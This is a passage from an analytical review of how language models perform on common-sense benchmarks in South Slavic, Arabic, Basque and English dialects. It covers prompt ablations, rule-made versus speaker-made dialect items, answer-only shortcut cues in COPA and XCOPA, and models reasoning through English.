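Unreadable answers can themselves result from poor understanding. A model may write that neither alternative fits because it can't make sense of the dialect, and a model that understands just as little but always picks a number scores 10 points higher. The other low scores in Cerkno are easier to interpret. GPT-3.5, mT0, Aya and Gemma were all within two standard errors of 50%, and GPT-4 was the only one of the ten models that clearly beat guessing. Mixtral was also compressed to four bits per weight to fit on one graphics card, which may have lowered its accuracy in every variety.

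### Learning the task or learning the dialect

Ten solved items can help a model in two ways. They demonstrate the task, and they provide thirty sentences in the dialect. The JSI team separated the two effects by removing parts of the ten-shot prompt:

- The *list* prompt contains the thirty sentences only as samples of the language, without saying which is a premise and which an alternative.
- The *task* prompt contains the ten items in full, with their questions and alternatives, but without the answers.

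The list prompt should help almost as much as the full version if the examples work by introducing the dialect, but only a little if they work by demonstrating the task. Mixtral's results on the 400 items were as follows.

| Prompt | Average of the four standard languages | Cerkno | Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.1% | 40.5% | 63.8% |
| List | 74.5% | 51.5% | 69.8% |
| Task | 78.6% | 49.2% | 74.5% |
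| Ten-shot, with answers | 78.0% | 50.0% | 74.8% |

Averaged over the two dialects, the list prompt raised scores by 8.6 points, compared with 10.3 for the full examples. Ljubešić, Kuzman and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from including the dialect in the prompt. The clearest result in the table is that the answers made almost no difference.

The rest of the conclusion has weaker support. More than half of the dialect gain comes from Cerkno, where Mixtral only rose from below chance to chance. It may have started giving readable answers without understanding Cerkno any better. In Torlak, the list prompt produced about half of the full gain. Mixtral also gained 5.4 points from lists of sentences in the standard languages, which it already handled fairly well. Part of the effect may come from the instructions, because the list prompt explains the task more fully than the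 zero-shot prompt. A list of English sentences under the same instructions would have shown whether it does, but the team reports no such run.

GPT-4's results are better evidence because it scored above chance from the start. On the 500 withheld test items, it averaged 75% over the three dialects with the zero-shot prompt, 83% with the list of bare sentences and 87% with the task prompt, which was the best result in the contest. Two thirds of the gain came with the list, and the gain was larger in Cerkno than in Torlak. The organisers had released no training or validation items for Chakavian, the contest's surprise dialect, but the team could still use the list and the task prompt there because neither needs answers to its examples.

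The Würzburg team also trained Mixtral on 400 solved items that contained no dialect, written either in English or in the standard language closest to each dialect. This worked about as well on the test items as using ten dialect items without answers, which again suggests that the models lacked exposure to the dialects rather than practice at the task.

Thirty short sentences can't contain much of a dialect's vocabulary. They more likely show how its spelling corresponds to the standard language, for example that *u* may appear where Slovenian has *v*. The same translator wrote these sentences and the test items, so GPT-4 may have partly learned one person's spelling habits, and sentences from another Cerkno speaker might help less.

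### Dictionaries, step-by-step reasoning and extra training items

In *Incorporating Dialect Understanding Into LLM Using RAG and Prompt Engineering Techniques*, Perak, Beliga and Meštrović (2024) of the University of Rijeka gave GPT-4 dictionaries instead of sample sentences. They used a Chakavian dictionary of about 10,800 words and a Cerkno one of about 4,000, but found no free dictionary of Torlak. GPT-4 expanded the definitions and added examples of usage. The team tested each prompt with and without the instruction to reason step by step.

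| GPT-4 on the 500 test items | Cerkno | Chakavian | Torlak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66.4% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Dictionary | 68.8% | 76.0% | – |
| Dictionary and reasoning | 70.8% | 76.4% | – |

GPT-4 scored 5.6 to 11 points lower in all three dialects when it was asked to reason. One of its explanations shows how this can happen. In the item, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether, as a result, she poured milk in the bowl or lost her appetite. The Chakavian word for the bug is *blago*, which usually means "treasure" in standard Croatian. GPT-4 took it to mean treasure and took *tiek* (appetite) to mean "thread". It chose the milk, explaining that pouring milk at least had something to do with cereal. That choice is sensible given the two vocabulary errors the reasoning was built on.

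This doesn't explain the loss of 8.8 points in Torlak, where GPT-4 understood most of the text. Reasoning also lowered its score by 4.7 points in standard Slovenian but raised it by 1.5 in Serbian and 2.3 in English, so the prompt itself may have hurt performance. Many newer models reason before answering by default, and a result from GPT-4 in early 2024 is weak evidence about them.

The dictionary helped in Cerkno, where combining it with reasoning raised the score by 4.4 points, but not in Chakavian. The Chakavian dictionary did not link *blago* to "bug", and it mainly records the speech of Kastav, while the test items use the speech of Žminj. Without a fixed spelling, a dictionary may also list a word in a form that the translator didn't use. Sample sentences avoid these mismatches, which may be why thirty of them helped GPT-4 more than thousands of dictionary entries.

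Scores also depend on the set-up. With Perak and colleagues' plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 64.3% in Cerkno and 88.3% in Torlak on the 400 training items, compared with 59.5% and 92.5% on the same items in the original experiment. The Rijeka team's prompt named the language, and they used the Cyrillic version of Torlak, while the original experiment used Latin script. A difference of four or five points between two papers on DIALECT-COPA therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between models.

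In *Data-Augmentation-Based Dialectal Adaptation for LLMs*, Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2024) of George Mason University used only models they could train. They started from Aya 101, a 13-billion-parameter model that covers 101 languages, and BERTić, a small model trained on Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian. To add to the 400 training items, they made new ones by swapping the premise with the correct answer. For example, one item has the premise "I poured water on my sleeping friend" and the correct result "My friend awoke". In the new item, "My friend awoke" is the premise and the water is the correct cause. The wrong alternative, that the friend snored, stays the same.

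They also used a translation program to translate COPA-style items, which GPT-4 had written in English, into the four standard languages. For Chakavian, they had Anthropic's Claude 3 translate the Croatian items with the help of conversion rules from online forums and a few translated song lyrics. Their best systems outscored every other open-weight entry in all three dialects and scored about the same as another team's zero-shot GPT-4. They combined several kinds of extra data, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In validation runs, mixing languages helped in Croatian, but leaving out the Cyrillic items helped in some varieties and hurt in others.

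### After 2024

GPT-4 and Mixtral are now old models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer results appear on an online dashboard run by CLASSLA, a knowledge centre for South Slavic languages. The dashboard covers COPA and PIQA as well as sentiment, news topics and text genres, according to Kuzman Pungeršek (2025), in *CLASSLA Annual Recap*. Readers can use it to look up which model does best in each language and dialect, according to Kuzman Pungeršek (2026), in *CLASSLA LLM Evaluation Dashboard for South Slavic Languages*. An accompanying paper, *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), reports that language models given no solved examples classify sentiment, topic and genre about as well in South Slavic languages as in English. GPT-4's COPA scores had already suggested similar results for the standard languages.

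Global PIQA also has versions in Cerkno, Chakavian and Torlak, so it can be used to check the COPA results. A model that does badly in Cerkno on both tests probably has trouble with the dialect, while a low score on COPA alone might come from the translator's writing. The percentages are not directly comparable because Global PIQA's parallel questions have four options and COPA's have two. After correcting for chance, 60% is 0.47 on Global PIQA and 0.20 on COPA.

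The dataset's repository record (Ljubešić, Kuzman, Rupnik and colleagues, 2024) dates the release of the dialect items to 26 April 2024. GPT-4 and Mixtral came out before then and can't have trained on them. Models with later training data may have seen the 400 training items in dialect, so higher scores on those items since 2024 are weaker evidence of progress than higher scores on the 500 withheld items.

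### One speaker, and no readers

Each dialect version records how one person writes. Ljubešić and colleagues call their texts one possible projection of a dialect into writing, and note that dialectologists regard dialects as purely spoken. GPT-4 lost 4.3 points in Torlak, but it might have lost 15 with a translator from another town, or with one from Lebane who followed the Serbian text less closely. Adding items from the same translator can't reduce this uncertainty, because even 1,000 items would reflect only one speaker. Having two or three people translate the same 100 items would show how much scores depend on the translator.

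No one measured how well people do on the dialect versions. People score 99% on English COPA, but no Cerkno speaker other than the translators has answered the Cerkno items. If people in neighbouring Idrija scored 90% because the improvised spelling confused them, GPT-4's 73.8% would look better than it does now. Speakers of standard Slovenian would also be a useful comparison, since Ljubešić and colleagues say that most of them would find some of these dialects hard to understand. GPT-4 might score higher on the Cerkno items than readers from Ljubljana, or much lower. A handful of people could answer the 100 validation items in an afternoon to provide these comparisons.

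The project plans to have native speakers read the items aloud. Recordings would remove the spelling problem and be closer to how people use the dialects. But a wrong answer might then come from an error in recognizing the speech, and reading the artificial sentences aloud would not make them more natural.

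## Do dialect items made by rules, by machine and by speakers give the same results?

The South Slavic dialect versions of COPA each come from a single human translator. Other teams have made dialect items by applying grammar rules to standard English, by correcting or checking a machine-generated draft, or by hiring a dozen speakers. If these methods lowered model scores by similar amounts, researchers could use the cheapest.

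### Changing the grammar by rule

*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) presents a program with 189 rules for 50 dialects of English. Each rule introduces one feature of grammar that linguists have recorded in an atlas of English varieties, and the vocabulary stays the same. The rule that drops "is" turns "She is always studying" into "She always studying", while the full set of rules for African American English turns it into "She always be studying". The program applies a rule wherever it fits if the feature is obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if the feature is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if the feature is rare.

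Seventy-two speakers of ten dialects checked 19,000 pairs of sentences. Of the 92 rules with enough judgements, 74 were right more than 95% of the time. But several rules may change the same sentence, and if eight changes are each right 95% of the time, all eight are right in only 66% of sentences. The speakers accepted 82.7% of the changed questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English, where the rules change more.

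In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied the program to over 32,000 questions from BoolQ, MMLU and the science exam dataset SciQ. They changed only the questions, leaving the answers and any accompanying passages in standard English. The table shows the loss in points over all questions, including those no rule changed.

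| Dialect | BoolQ, Mistral 7B | BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini | SciQ, Mistral 7B | SciQ, GPT-4o-mini | MMLU, Mistral 7B | MMLU, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Appalachian | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Southern | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| African American | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Indian | 4.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
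| Singaporean | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

These losses are much smaller than the "up to 20%" in the paper's abstract, which counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English and so ignores those it gets right only in dialect. Gemma 2B, the third model, scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English, yet it lost 21.5% by this measure. It got about 7% of all the questions right only in standard English and another 7% right only in dialect, as one would expect from a model that is often guessing.

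On the 6,772 MMLU questions that the rules changed, GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% in standard English and 65.4% in Chicano English, a loss of 1.1 points. The paper reports a loss of 6.1 points, but it compares the model's score on those questions in Chicano English with its score on all 11,672 questions in standard English.

### The cost of a single rule

The advantage of rules is that researchers can apply them one at a time. Pan and colleagues did this for each dialect's obligatory features and measured the loss on the questions where each rule applies.

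| Rule | Questions | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "It" for "there" ("How many kcal is it in one gram of ethanol?") | 1,629 | 3.1 |
| Adding "can or not?" to a question | 3,759 | 3.0 |
| Passive with "give" | 895 | 2.7 |
| Moving a phrase to the front | 14,760 | 1.8 |
| "Y'all" for "you" | 1,377 | 1.3 |
| Dropping prepositions | 28,036 | 1.2 |
| Dropping "is" or "are" before a noun ("Alpha emission a type of what?") | 5,911 | 1.0 |
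| Dropping the plural ending | 16,804 | 0.3 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that three rules ("it" for "there", "y'all", and the dropped "is") explain most of the loss in several dialects, but this is true only of the questions where those rules apply. African American English has all three features and lowered the models' scores by about 1.4 points on average over all questions. If the effects of the three rules added up, they would account for about 0.4 of those points.

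The effects don't simply add up. On 4,452 questions where three Singaporean rules all fit, the separate losses summed to 1.2 points, but applying the rules together lowered the score by 2.0. The losses for individual rules therefore can't predict the loss for a whole dialect.

Some of the loss may also come from sentences that no speaker would write. The atlas describes "y'all" as a plural pronoun, but the rule also puts it in exam questions addressed to a single reader, as in "Y'all gotta construct a 94% confidence interval". GPT-4o-mini answered the original question correctly but gave the value for a 95% interval in the dialect version. The model may have trouble with Southern English, or just with this odd sentence.

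### Machine drafts in Arabic and Basque

Ziems and colleagues know of no comparable catalogue of dialect grammar for other languages, so teams working on Arabic and Basque dialects have used machine translation. *AraDiCE* (Mousi, Durrani and colleagues, 2024) includes Levantine and Egyptian versions of PIQA (1,838 items) and WinoGrande (1,267 items), among other tests. The team translated the English into standard Arabic with Google Translate, then into dialect with a system they had trained on dialect translations. Thirty-two native speakers corrected about 45,000 items across all the tests, one speaker per item, and expert translators reviewed a random sample.

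On PIQA and WinoGrande, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B did much worse in the dialects than in English, while Jais, a model built for Arabic, did best overall. The drop from English combines the effect of Arabic itself with the effect of dialect. The team's reading comprehension results separate the two. On BoolQ, Llama 3 scored 85% in English, 74% in standard Arabic, 73% in Egyptian and 71% in Levantine, so most of its loss came between English and standard Arabic. Jais lost more between standard Arabic and the dialects on Belebele, falling from 57% to 49% in both dialects.

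Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri made a Basque test of physical common sense with even less human work on the dialect. The test, described in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026), has 356 five-sentence stories, 117 plausible and 239 implausible. In one implausible story, George fills a glass with water and heats it in the microwave, and the water gets cold. People translated the stories from Italian into standard Basque and localised them. Latxa, a language model trained for Basque, then rewrote them in the Western dialect, and one linguist who speaks it natively checked the result. The linguist found some invented words, such as *totame* for *tomate* (tomato), and some verbs that didn't agree with their nouns.

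| Model | Standard Basque | Western Basque | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.8% | 74.2% | 10.7 |
| Latxa 3.1 70B | 81.5% | 80.3% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.0% | 64.6% | 1.4 |
| Latxa 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 63.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 62.4% | 57.9% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 51.1% | 6.2 |

A model that called every story implausible would score 67.1%, so only the two 70-billion-parameter models clearly show any skill. Bengoetxea and colleagues credit Latxa's small loss to its training in Basque, which is plausible, but a Latxa model also generated the dialect version. The words it invented and the spellings it uses most may be easier for Latxa than for Llama, and perhaps easier for Latxa than text by a Western Basque speaker would be. Llama's loss of 38 stories could be too large for the same reason. Testing both models on a human translator's version would show how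 much of the 10-point difference between them comes from using a Latxa model to generate the test.

### COPA in English dialects, rewritten by GPT-4o

*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 English tests, including 500 COPA items, in five dialects. The prompt included three example translations per dialect. Native speakers of each dialect rated a sample of 120 translations, and the average scores for meaning, fluency and style were between 6.0 and 6.6 out of 7.

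DeepSeek-V3 scored about 97% on COPA in standard English. In African American, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, its score changed by less than a point, rising in three of the four. The only noticeable drop was in Jamaican English, where it lost 2.4 points, or about 12 items.

The same model's score on the Winograd Schema Challenge fell from about 82% to 55% in every dialect except Indian English, where it was 63%. It seems unlikely that a model can follow Chicano English almost perfectly in COPA but do little better than guess on another test of short sentences. Each Winograd item depends on one pronoun, and GPT-4o may have changed or dropped it when rewriting the item. Gupta and colleagues don't investigate the cause, so the 27-point drop shouldn't be treated as a measure of the dialects' difficulty until somebody has read the items.

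### Does machine output drift towards the standard?

Machine translation from a standard language into a dialect may keep too much of the standard wording, and editors have little reason to replace words that are acceptable in the dialect. The dialect version would then be too easy and would understate how much worse models do on dialect.

There is some evidence of this drift. Gupta and colleagues removed about 15% of the COPA items in African American and Indian English, and 60% of the BoolQ items in Indian English, because GPT-4o had left them too close to the original. Some of the removed items may be accurate, since educated written Indian English can be very close to the standard. Removing them also biases the test in the opposite direction, because the remaining items contain more dialect than GPT-4o's typical output.

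*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) measures the drift with a score that runs from 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for strong dialect. Output from Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Arabic model averaged only 0.40 when it translated into dialect, and 0.21 when it translated from dialect into standard Arabic. Mousi and colleagues used a specialised system and human editors, so their items may be better, but they don't report this score for the finished versions.

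A model drifts towards the variety it writes most easily, which is usually the standard language. The Basque stories are an exception. Bengoetxea and colleagues chose the Western dialect for them partly because Latxa tended to produce it anyway.

Translating by hand avoids the patterns that machine translation introduces. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025) contains about 3,000 multiple-choice exam questions translated manually into five Arabic dialects, and 19 open-weight models scored substantially lower in dialect than in standard Arabic. But its questions are different from those in AraDiCE, so comparing the drops in score can't show how much the translation method matters.

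### Rewriting by speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, built a test called ReDial by hiring 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 prompts from tests of programming, maths, logic and planning. The speakers had to make each prompt sound natural without changing numbers, names or other essential information, though they could add fillers. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep them from using AI. A second speaker edited each prompt for naturalness. People who didn't speak the dialect then checked that the information was intact, with GPT-4o as a further check.

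| Model | Standard English | African American English | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.8% | 27.4% | 11.4 |

All the models in the study lost an average of 6.8 points. GPT-4o's loss came mostly from the 240 planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2% in dialect. It lost only about 3 points on the other 976 prompts. Telling it to reason step by step raised its dialect planning score to 66.2%, so it could evidently read most of those problems.

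The speakers' versions are more natural than rule-made ones, but they change many things at once. In one programming prompt, the standard English "Check if in given list of numbers" became "Aight, Listen. Say you got a list of numbers yeah?" The versions differ in grammar, vocabulary, spelling, length, tone and instructions about how to answer. GPT-4o sometimes failed a programming problem because it treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark and didn't give the function that name. This matters to a speaker who wants working code, but the error is in naming the function rather than in solving the problem.

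Rewriting can also damage an item. In one maths problem, a man sold 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday. On Sunday he sold 5 more boxes of gingerbread than on Saturday and "15 more boxes of ...". GPT-4o took this to mean 15 more than on Saturday and noticed that this contradicts the stated difference of 4. Lin and colleagues count this as faulty reasoning because the intended meaning is 15 boxes in total, but GPT-4o's reading is at least as natural.

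### Rules and speakers on the same questions

Two of these studies compare rule-made questions with human versions of the same questions, and they reach opposite results. Ziems and colleagues used CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, and had speakers of Indian English correct or remove any rule-made changes they found ungrammatical. BERT scored 77.2 in standard English and lost 6.4 points on the rule-made version and 4.9 on the corrected one. RoBERTa, a similar model, lost 5.7 and 4.1, so using the rules alone slightly overestimated the loss for both models.

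Lin and colleagues applied the Multi-VALUE rules to ReDial's standard English prompts and tested five models. Scores fell further as the rules added more dialect features, but even with the rules at full strength, the drops were generally far smaller than on the speakers' versions. Only Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, had a larger drop on the rule-made version.

The two results are compatible because the speakers had different tasks. The Indian English speakers edited the rules' output, mostly to make it less unusual. This reduced the number of changed questions from 6,825 to 5,289, so some of the smaller loss may come from the test containing less dialect. ReDial's speakers started from standard English and could change anything except the essential information. For instance, they replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", which no grammar rule would do. In GPT-4o's results, phrases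 like this predicted failure somewhat better than a list of well-known dialect words did.

Dialect items made by rules therefore seem to show fairly well how much dialect grammar lowers scores, but to underestimate the effect of a whole dialect. The vocabulary that the rules leave out would matter even more in a dialect like Chakavian, whose COPA translation has words that standard Croatian lacks.

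### How far the common-sense results agree

Nearly all the studies find that models do worse in dialect, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the dialect, the model and the task. Losses were larger on the ReDial items rewritten by speakers than on the COPA items rewritten by GPT-4o. This may be because the speakers' versions were more authentic, or because long planning problems offer more chances to misread a condition than COPA's three short sentences. Neither Multi-VALUE study used common-sense items.

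On common-sense tests alone, the losses range from zero for DeepSeek-V3 on COPA in African American English to 10.7 points for Llama in Western Basque and 36.5 for GPT-4 in Cerkno. How the items were written can't explain most of this range, since human translators produced both the Cerkno version and the Torlak version, on which GPT-4 lost only 4.3 points. A more likely explanation is that models were trained on far more African American English than Cerkno, and that African American English is closer in spelling and vocabulary to standard English than Cerkno is to standard Slovenian.

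Comparing the three methods directly would take fairly little work. Gupta and colleagues already have two versions of COPA in African American English, one made by rules and one by GPT-4o. Speakers would only have to rewrite the same 500 items, and the same models could then answer all three versions.

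## Does a correct answer show common sense in the tested language?

A model can pick the right alternative in a Swahili item for reasons that have little to do with Swahili or common sense. The wording of the alternatives may give the answer away, or the model may translate the item into English and solve it there. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because a model can understand an item and still answer it incorrectly.

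### Cues in the alternatives

In one COPA item, the premise is that a man broke his toe, and the two alternatives for the cause are that he got a hole in his sock or that he dropped a hammer on his foot. A reader needs the premise to tell which alternative is better. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on the alternatives alone, and it scored 59.6% when it should have scored about 50%.

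They trace this result to common words spread unevenly between right and wrong alternatives. For each word, they counted the development items in which only one alternative contains it, and how often that alternative is right.

| Word | Items where only one alternative has it (of 500) | That alternative is right |
|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% |
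| in | 47 | 55.3% |

Each of these cues is weak. A program that chose the alternative with "a" in those 106 items and guessed on the rest would score 51.6%. Only "the" is more than two standard errors from 50%, and with so many words to check, a few would be this uneven by chance. The words probably explain only part of the 59.6%. Some of it may come from meaning, because some events are more likely than others regardless of the premise.

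To test whether models use such cues when they see the whole item, Kavumba and colleagues split the 500 test items into 190 "easy" ones, which RoBERTa had solved without the premise in all three training runs, and 310 "hard" ones. BERT scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones. A word-count method from 2017 scored 75.3% and 69.0%, so BERT improved on older methods mostly on items that a model can solve from the alternatives alone.

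Their remedy was a new training set, Balanced COPA. Five fluent English speakers wrote a second premise for each of the 500 development items that made the other alternative correct. In one original item, a stain came out of a shirt, and the correct cause is "I bleached the shirt" rather than "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored item, the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is correct. Every alternative is right once and wrong once, so the alternatives alone give no clue to the answer. The new items are slightly harder for people, who got 97% right in a sample of 100, compared with 100% on the originals.

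| Model and training items | All test items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT, 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT, 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa, 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa, 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that BERT can learn the task once the cues are gone, and that RoBERTa hardly relied on them. But the gap between RoBERTa's scores on easy and hard items also shrank, from 6.3 points to 2.0, when it trained on the same number of balanced items. With that many items, balancing lowered the scores on easy items and left those on hard items almost unchanged. Scores on hard items improved only when the training set was twice as large.

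Researchers now mostly test models without training them on COPA, so the models have had little chance to learn that an alternative containing "a" is slightly more likely to be correct. Without COPA training, BERT scored 66.2% on the easy items and 66.7% on the hard ones by using its pretrained ability to predict whether one sentence follows another. Cues in the meaning of the alternatives are harder to avoid. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa still scored 78% on COPA when the words of each alternative were shuffled, and treats this as a sign of superficial cues. That reading is debatable, because a person could also work out from "foot his on hammer a dropped he" why the man's toe was broken.

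### XCOPA without its premises

Ponti and colleagues ran a similar test in ten languages with XLM-R Large, which had been trained for the task on English items. In one run they hid the premise, and in another they hid the question, which specifies whether to choose a cause or a result.

| Language | Premise hidden | Question hidden | Full item |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.0% | 76.2% | 84.2% |
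| Mandarin | 63.2% | 70.8% | 78.6% |
| Indonesian | 62.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| Thai | 60.6% | 70.2% | 72.8% |
| Tamil | 60.2% | 64.4% | 73.0% |
| Vietnamese | 60.2% | 69.8% | 73.8% |
| Turkish | 58.8% | 69.2% | 74.4% |
| Italian | 56.6% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| Estonian | 56.2% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| Swahili | 56.0% | 59.0% | 59.2% |

Without premises, a score of 63% on 500 items is 5.8 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, and even the Swahili score is 2.7 standard errors above it. Ponti and colleagues nevertheless describe these scores as not much better than chance.

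The shortcut evidently still works after translation, probably because the correct alternative tends to describe the more ordinary event and a faithful translation keeps that difference. The shortcut can't depend mainly on "a" and "the", because Mandarin has no articles and the model did as well in Mandarin as in English. Translation can also add new clues, such as a verb ending that fits only one option.

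The shortcut adds 13 points in Mandarin but only 6 in Swahili. The Swahili translation may have lost some of the cues, or XLM-R may understand Swahili less well. It also did worst on the full items in Swahili, and a model has to understand the alternatives to judge which is more ordinary. Either way, the shortcut may widen the gap between languages. Scores are 25 points higher in English than in Swahili on full items and 7 points higher without premises.

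The model scored 59.2% in Swahili with the premise and 56.0% without it, a difference of only 16 items. It could therefore have reached most of its score without using the premise, so the score may not show even a little common sense in Swahili. This is uncertain, because a model that sees the whole item may not use the same cues as one that sees only the answer choices.

Hiding the question made no real difference in Italian or Swahili. This result is hard to reconcile with Ponti and colleagues' conclusion that the task requires causal reasoning over every part of the item. In many items, only one alternative has any causal link to the premise, so a model can answer correctly by matching related events, without identifying which came first.

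A shortcut that yields 63% can't explain newer models' scores of 97%, but it matters more for low scores. GPT-4's 59.5% in the Cerkno dialect is no higher than what RoBERTa got from the English alternatives alone. Testing models without the premises in each language would give a better baseline than 50% and take almost no extra work. Balanced versions would also take fairly little work, because the Croatian, Serbian, Macedonian and dialect translations include all 500 development items and translators would only have to add the 500 new premises.

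### Solving the item in English

In *translate-test*, researchers translate the test items into English before giving them to the model. Ponti and colleagues did this with Google Translate for every XCOPA language except Quechua, which the service didn't yet cover. They tested XLM-R Large and RoBERTa Large, a comparable model trained only on English.

| Language | XLM-R, original language | XLM-R, English translation | RoBERTa, English translation |
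|---|---|---|---|
| Haitian Creole | 52.8% | 70.0% | 73.8% |
| Swahili | 59.2% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Estonian | 71.4% | 76.8% | 81.0% |
| Italian | 72.6% | 74.6% | 77.8% |
| Thai | 72.8% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Tamil | 73.0% | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| Vietnamese | 73.8% | 77.8% | 81.0% |
| Turkish | 74.4% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Mandarin | 78.6% | 78.4% | 86.0% |
| Indonesian | 79.8% | 79.6% | 82.2% |

An English-only model given machine translations beat the multilingual model XLM-R in every language but Thai. Its average lead was 7.8 points. About half of that (4.1 points) came from the translation, and the rest from replacing XLM-R with a model that didn't divide its capacity among 100 languages. The benefit of translation was concentrated in Haitian Creole, which was absent from XLM-R's training data, and in Swahili. In the other eight languages, translation raised XLM-R's score by only 1.1 points on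 average.

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, repeated the comparison on three XCOPA languages with two newer open-weight models, but had the models do the translating themselves. The direct prompt was an instruction in the original language to reason step by step and answer, and the other was an instruction in English to translate the item and then solve it.

| Language | DeepSeek V3.1, direct | DeepSeek V3.1, via English | Llama 3.3 70B, direct | Llama 3.3 70B, via English |
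|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 97.0% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Indonesian | 95.8% | 96.8% | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Swahili | 87.4% | 91.8% | 83.0% | 89.0% |

Going through English no longer matters in Mandarin or Indonesian, but it still helps in Swahili. DeepSeek solved 48 Swahili items only via English and 26 only directly, a gain of 4.4 points with a standard error of about 1.7. Llama's 6-point gain is even clearer.

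Some of the gain may come from the English instructions rather than the translation. On Global MMLU, Wu and colleagues also tried English instructions with untranslated questions, which raised the Swahili score from 75.5% to 79.6%. Translating the questions as well raised it to 81.0%. In Korean, English instructions alone raised the score from 36.7% with the direct prompt to 86.6%. Something probably went wrong with the Korean instructions, which came from Google Translate. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the models saw too little Korean in training, but a model that can't read Korean wouldn't get 86.6% on Korean questions.

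Other tasks show a similar split between languages. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), translating school maths problems into English raised a small model's score from 2.8% to 8.4% in Swahili and from 4.4% to 12.4% in Telugu, but lowered it by 6 to 8 points in French, Japanese and Russian. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translation raised Llama's fact-checking accuracy in Romanian from 17.9% to 50.5%. Llama scored 80% on English originals, so translation also loses some information.

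A model can still use English internally when asked to answer directly. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) cites several studies in which the middle layers of multilingual models represented text in a form close to English, and language-specific processing appeared mainly in the later layers. Many models that write out their reasoning do so in English. In Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge's *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned in English on at least 92% of questions in every language tested.

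If a model solves a Swahili item this way, the right answer shows that it could get the meaning of three Swahili sentences and that it knows, from text in some language, what usually causes what. That is enough for many purposes, such as explaining to a Swahili speaker why a pipe is leaking. But it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything from Swahili text about how Swahili speakers live. XCOPA also makes working through English unusually easy, because every item was first written in English. Translating an item back produces something close to the original, which the model may have seen in training.

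### Misunderstanding the item or failing to solve it

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that many multilingual tests hardly measure language ability. They sorted by cause all the errors that Qwen3-235B-Thinking made on two tests, MT-AIME24 (translated competition maths problems) and INCLUDE (exam questions written in each language). On MT-AIME24, every error in French, Russian and Thai was a failure of reasoning rather than a misunderstood question. On INCLUDE, over 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in factual knowledge. Four other models gave similar results, with misunderstandings rarely above 25% of errors in any language on MT-AIME24 or 10% on INCLUDE.

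Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, seem to find the opposite. They gave Qwen3-4B maths problems in ten languages and, in some runs, began its reasoning with the original English version of the problem. On the easiest problems, this raised the Swahili score from 29.3% to 88.0%. To estimate how much of the gap to the best language comes from poor understanding, they also tried taking the answer from the model's reasoning instead of its final response, in case it made mistakes when writing up the answer. The points due to understanding are

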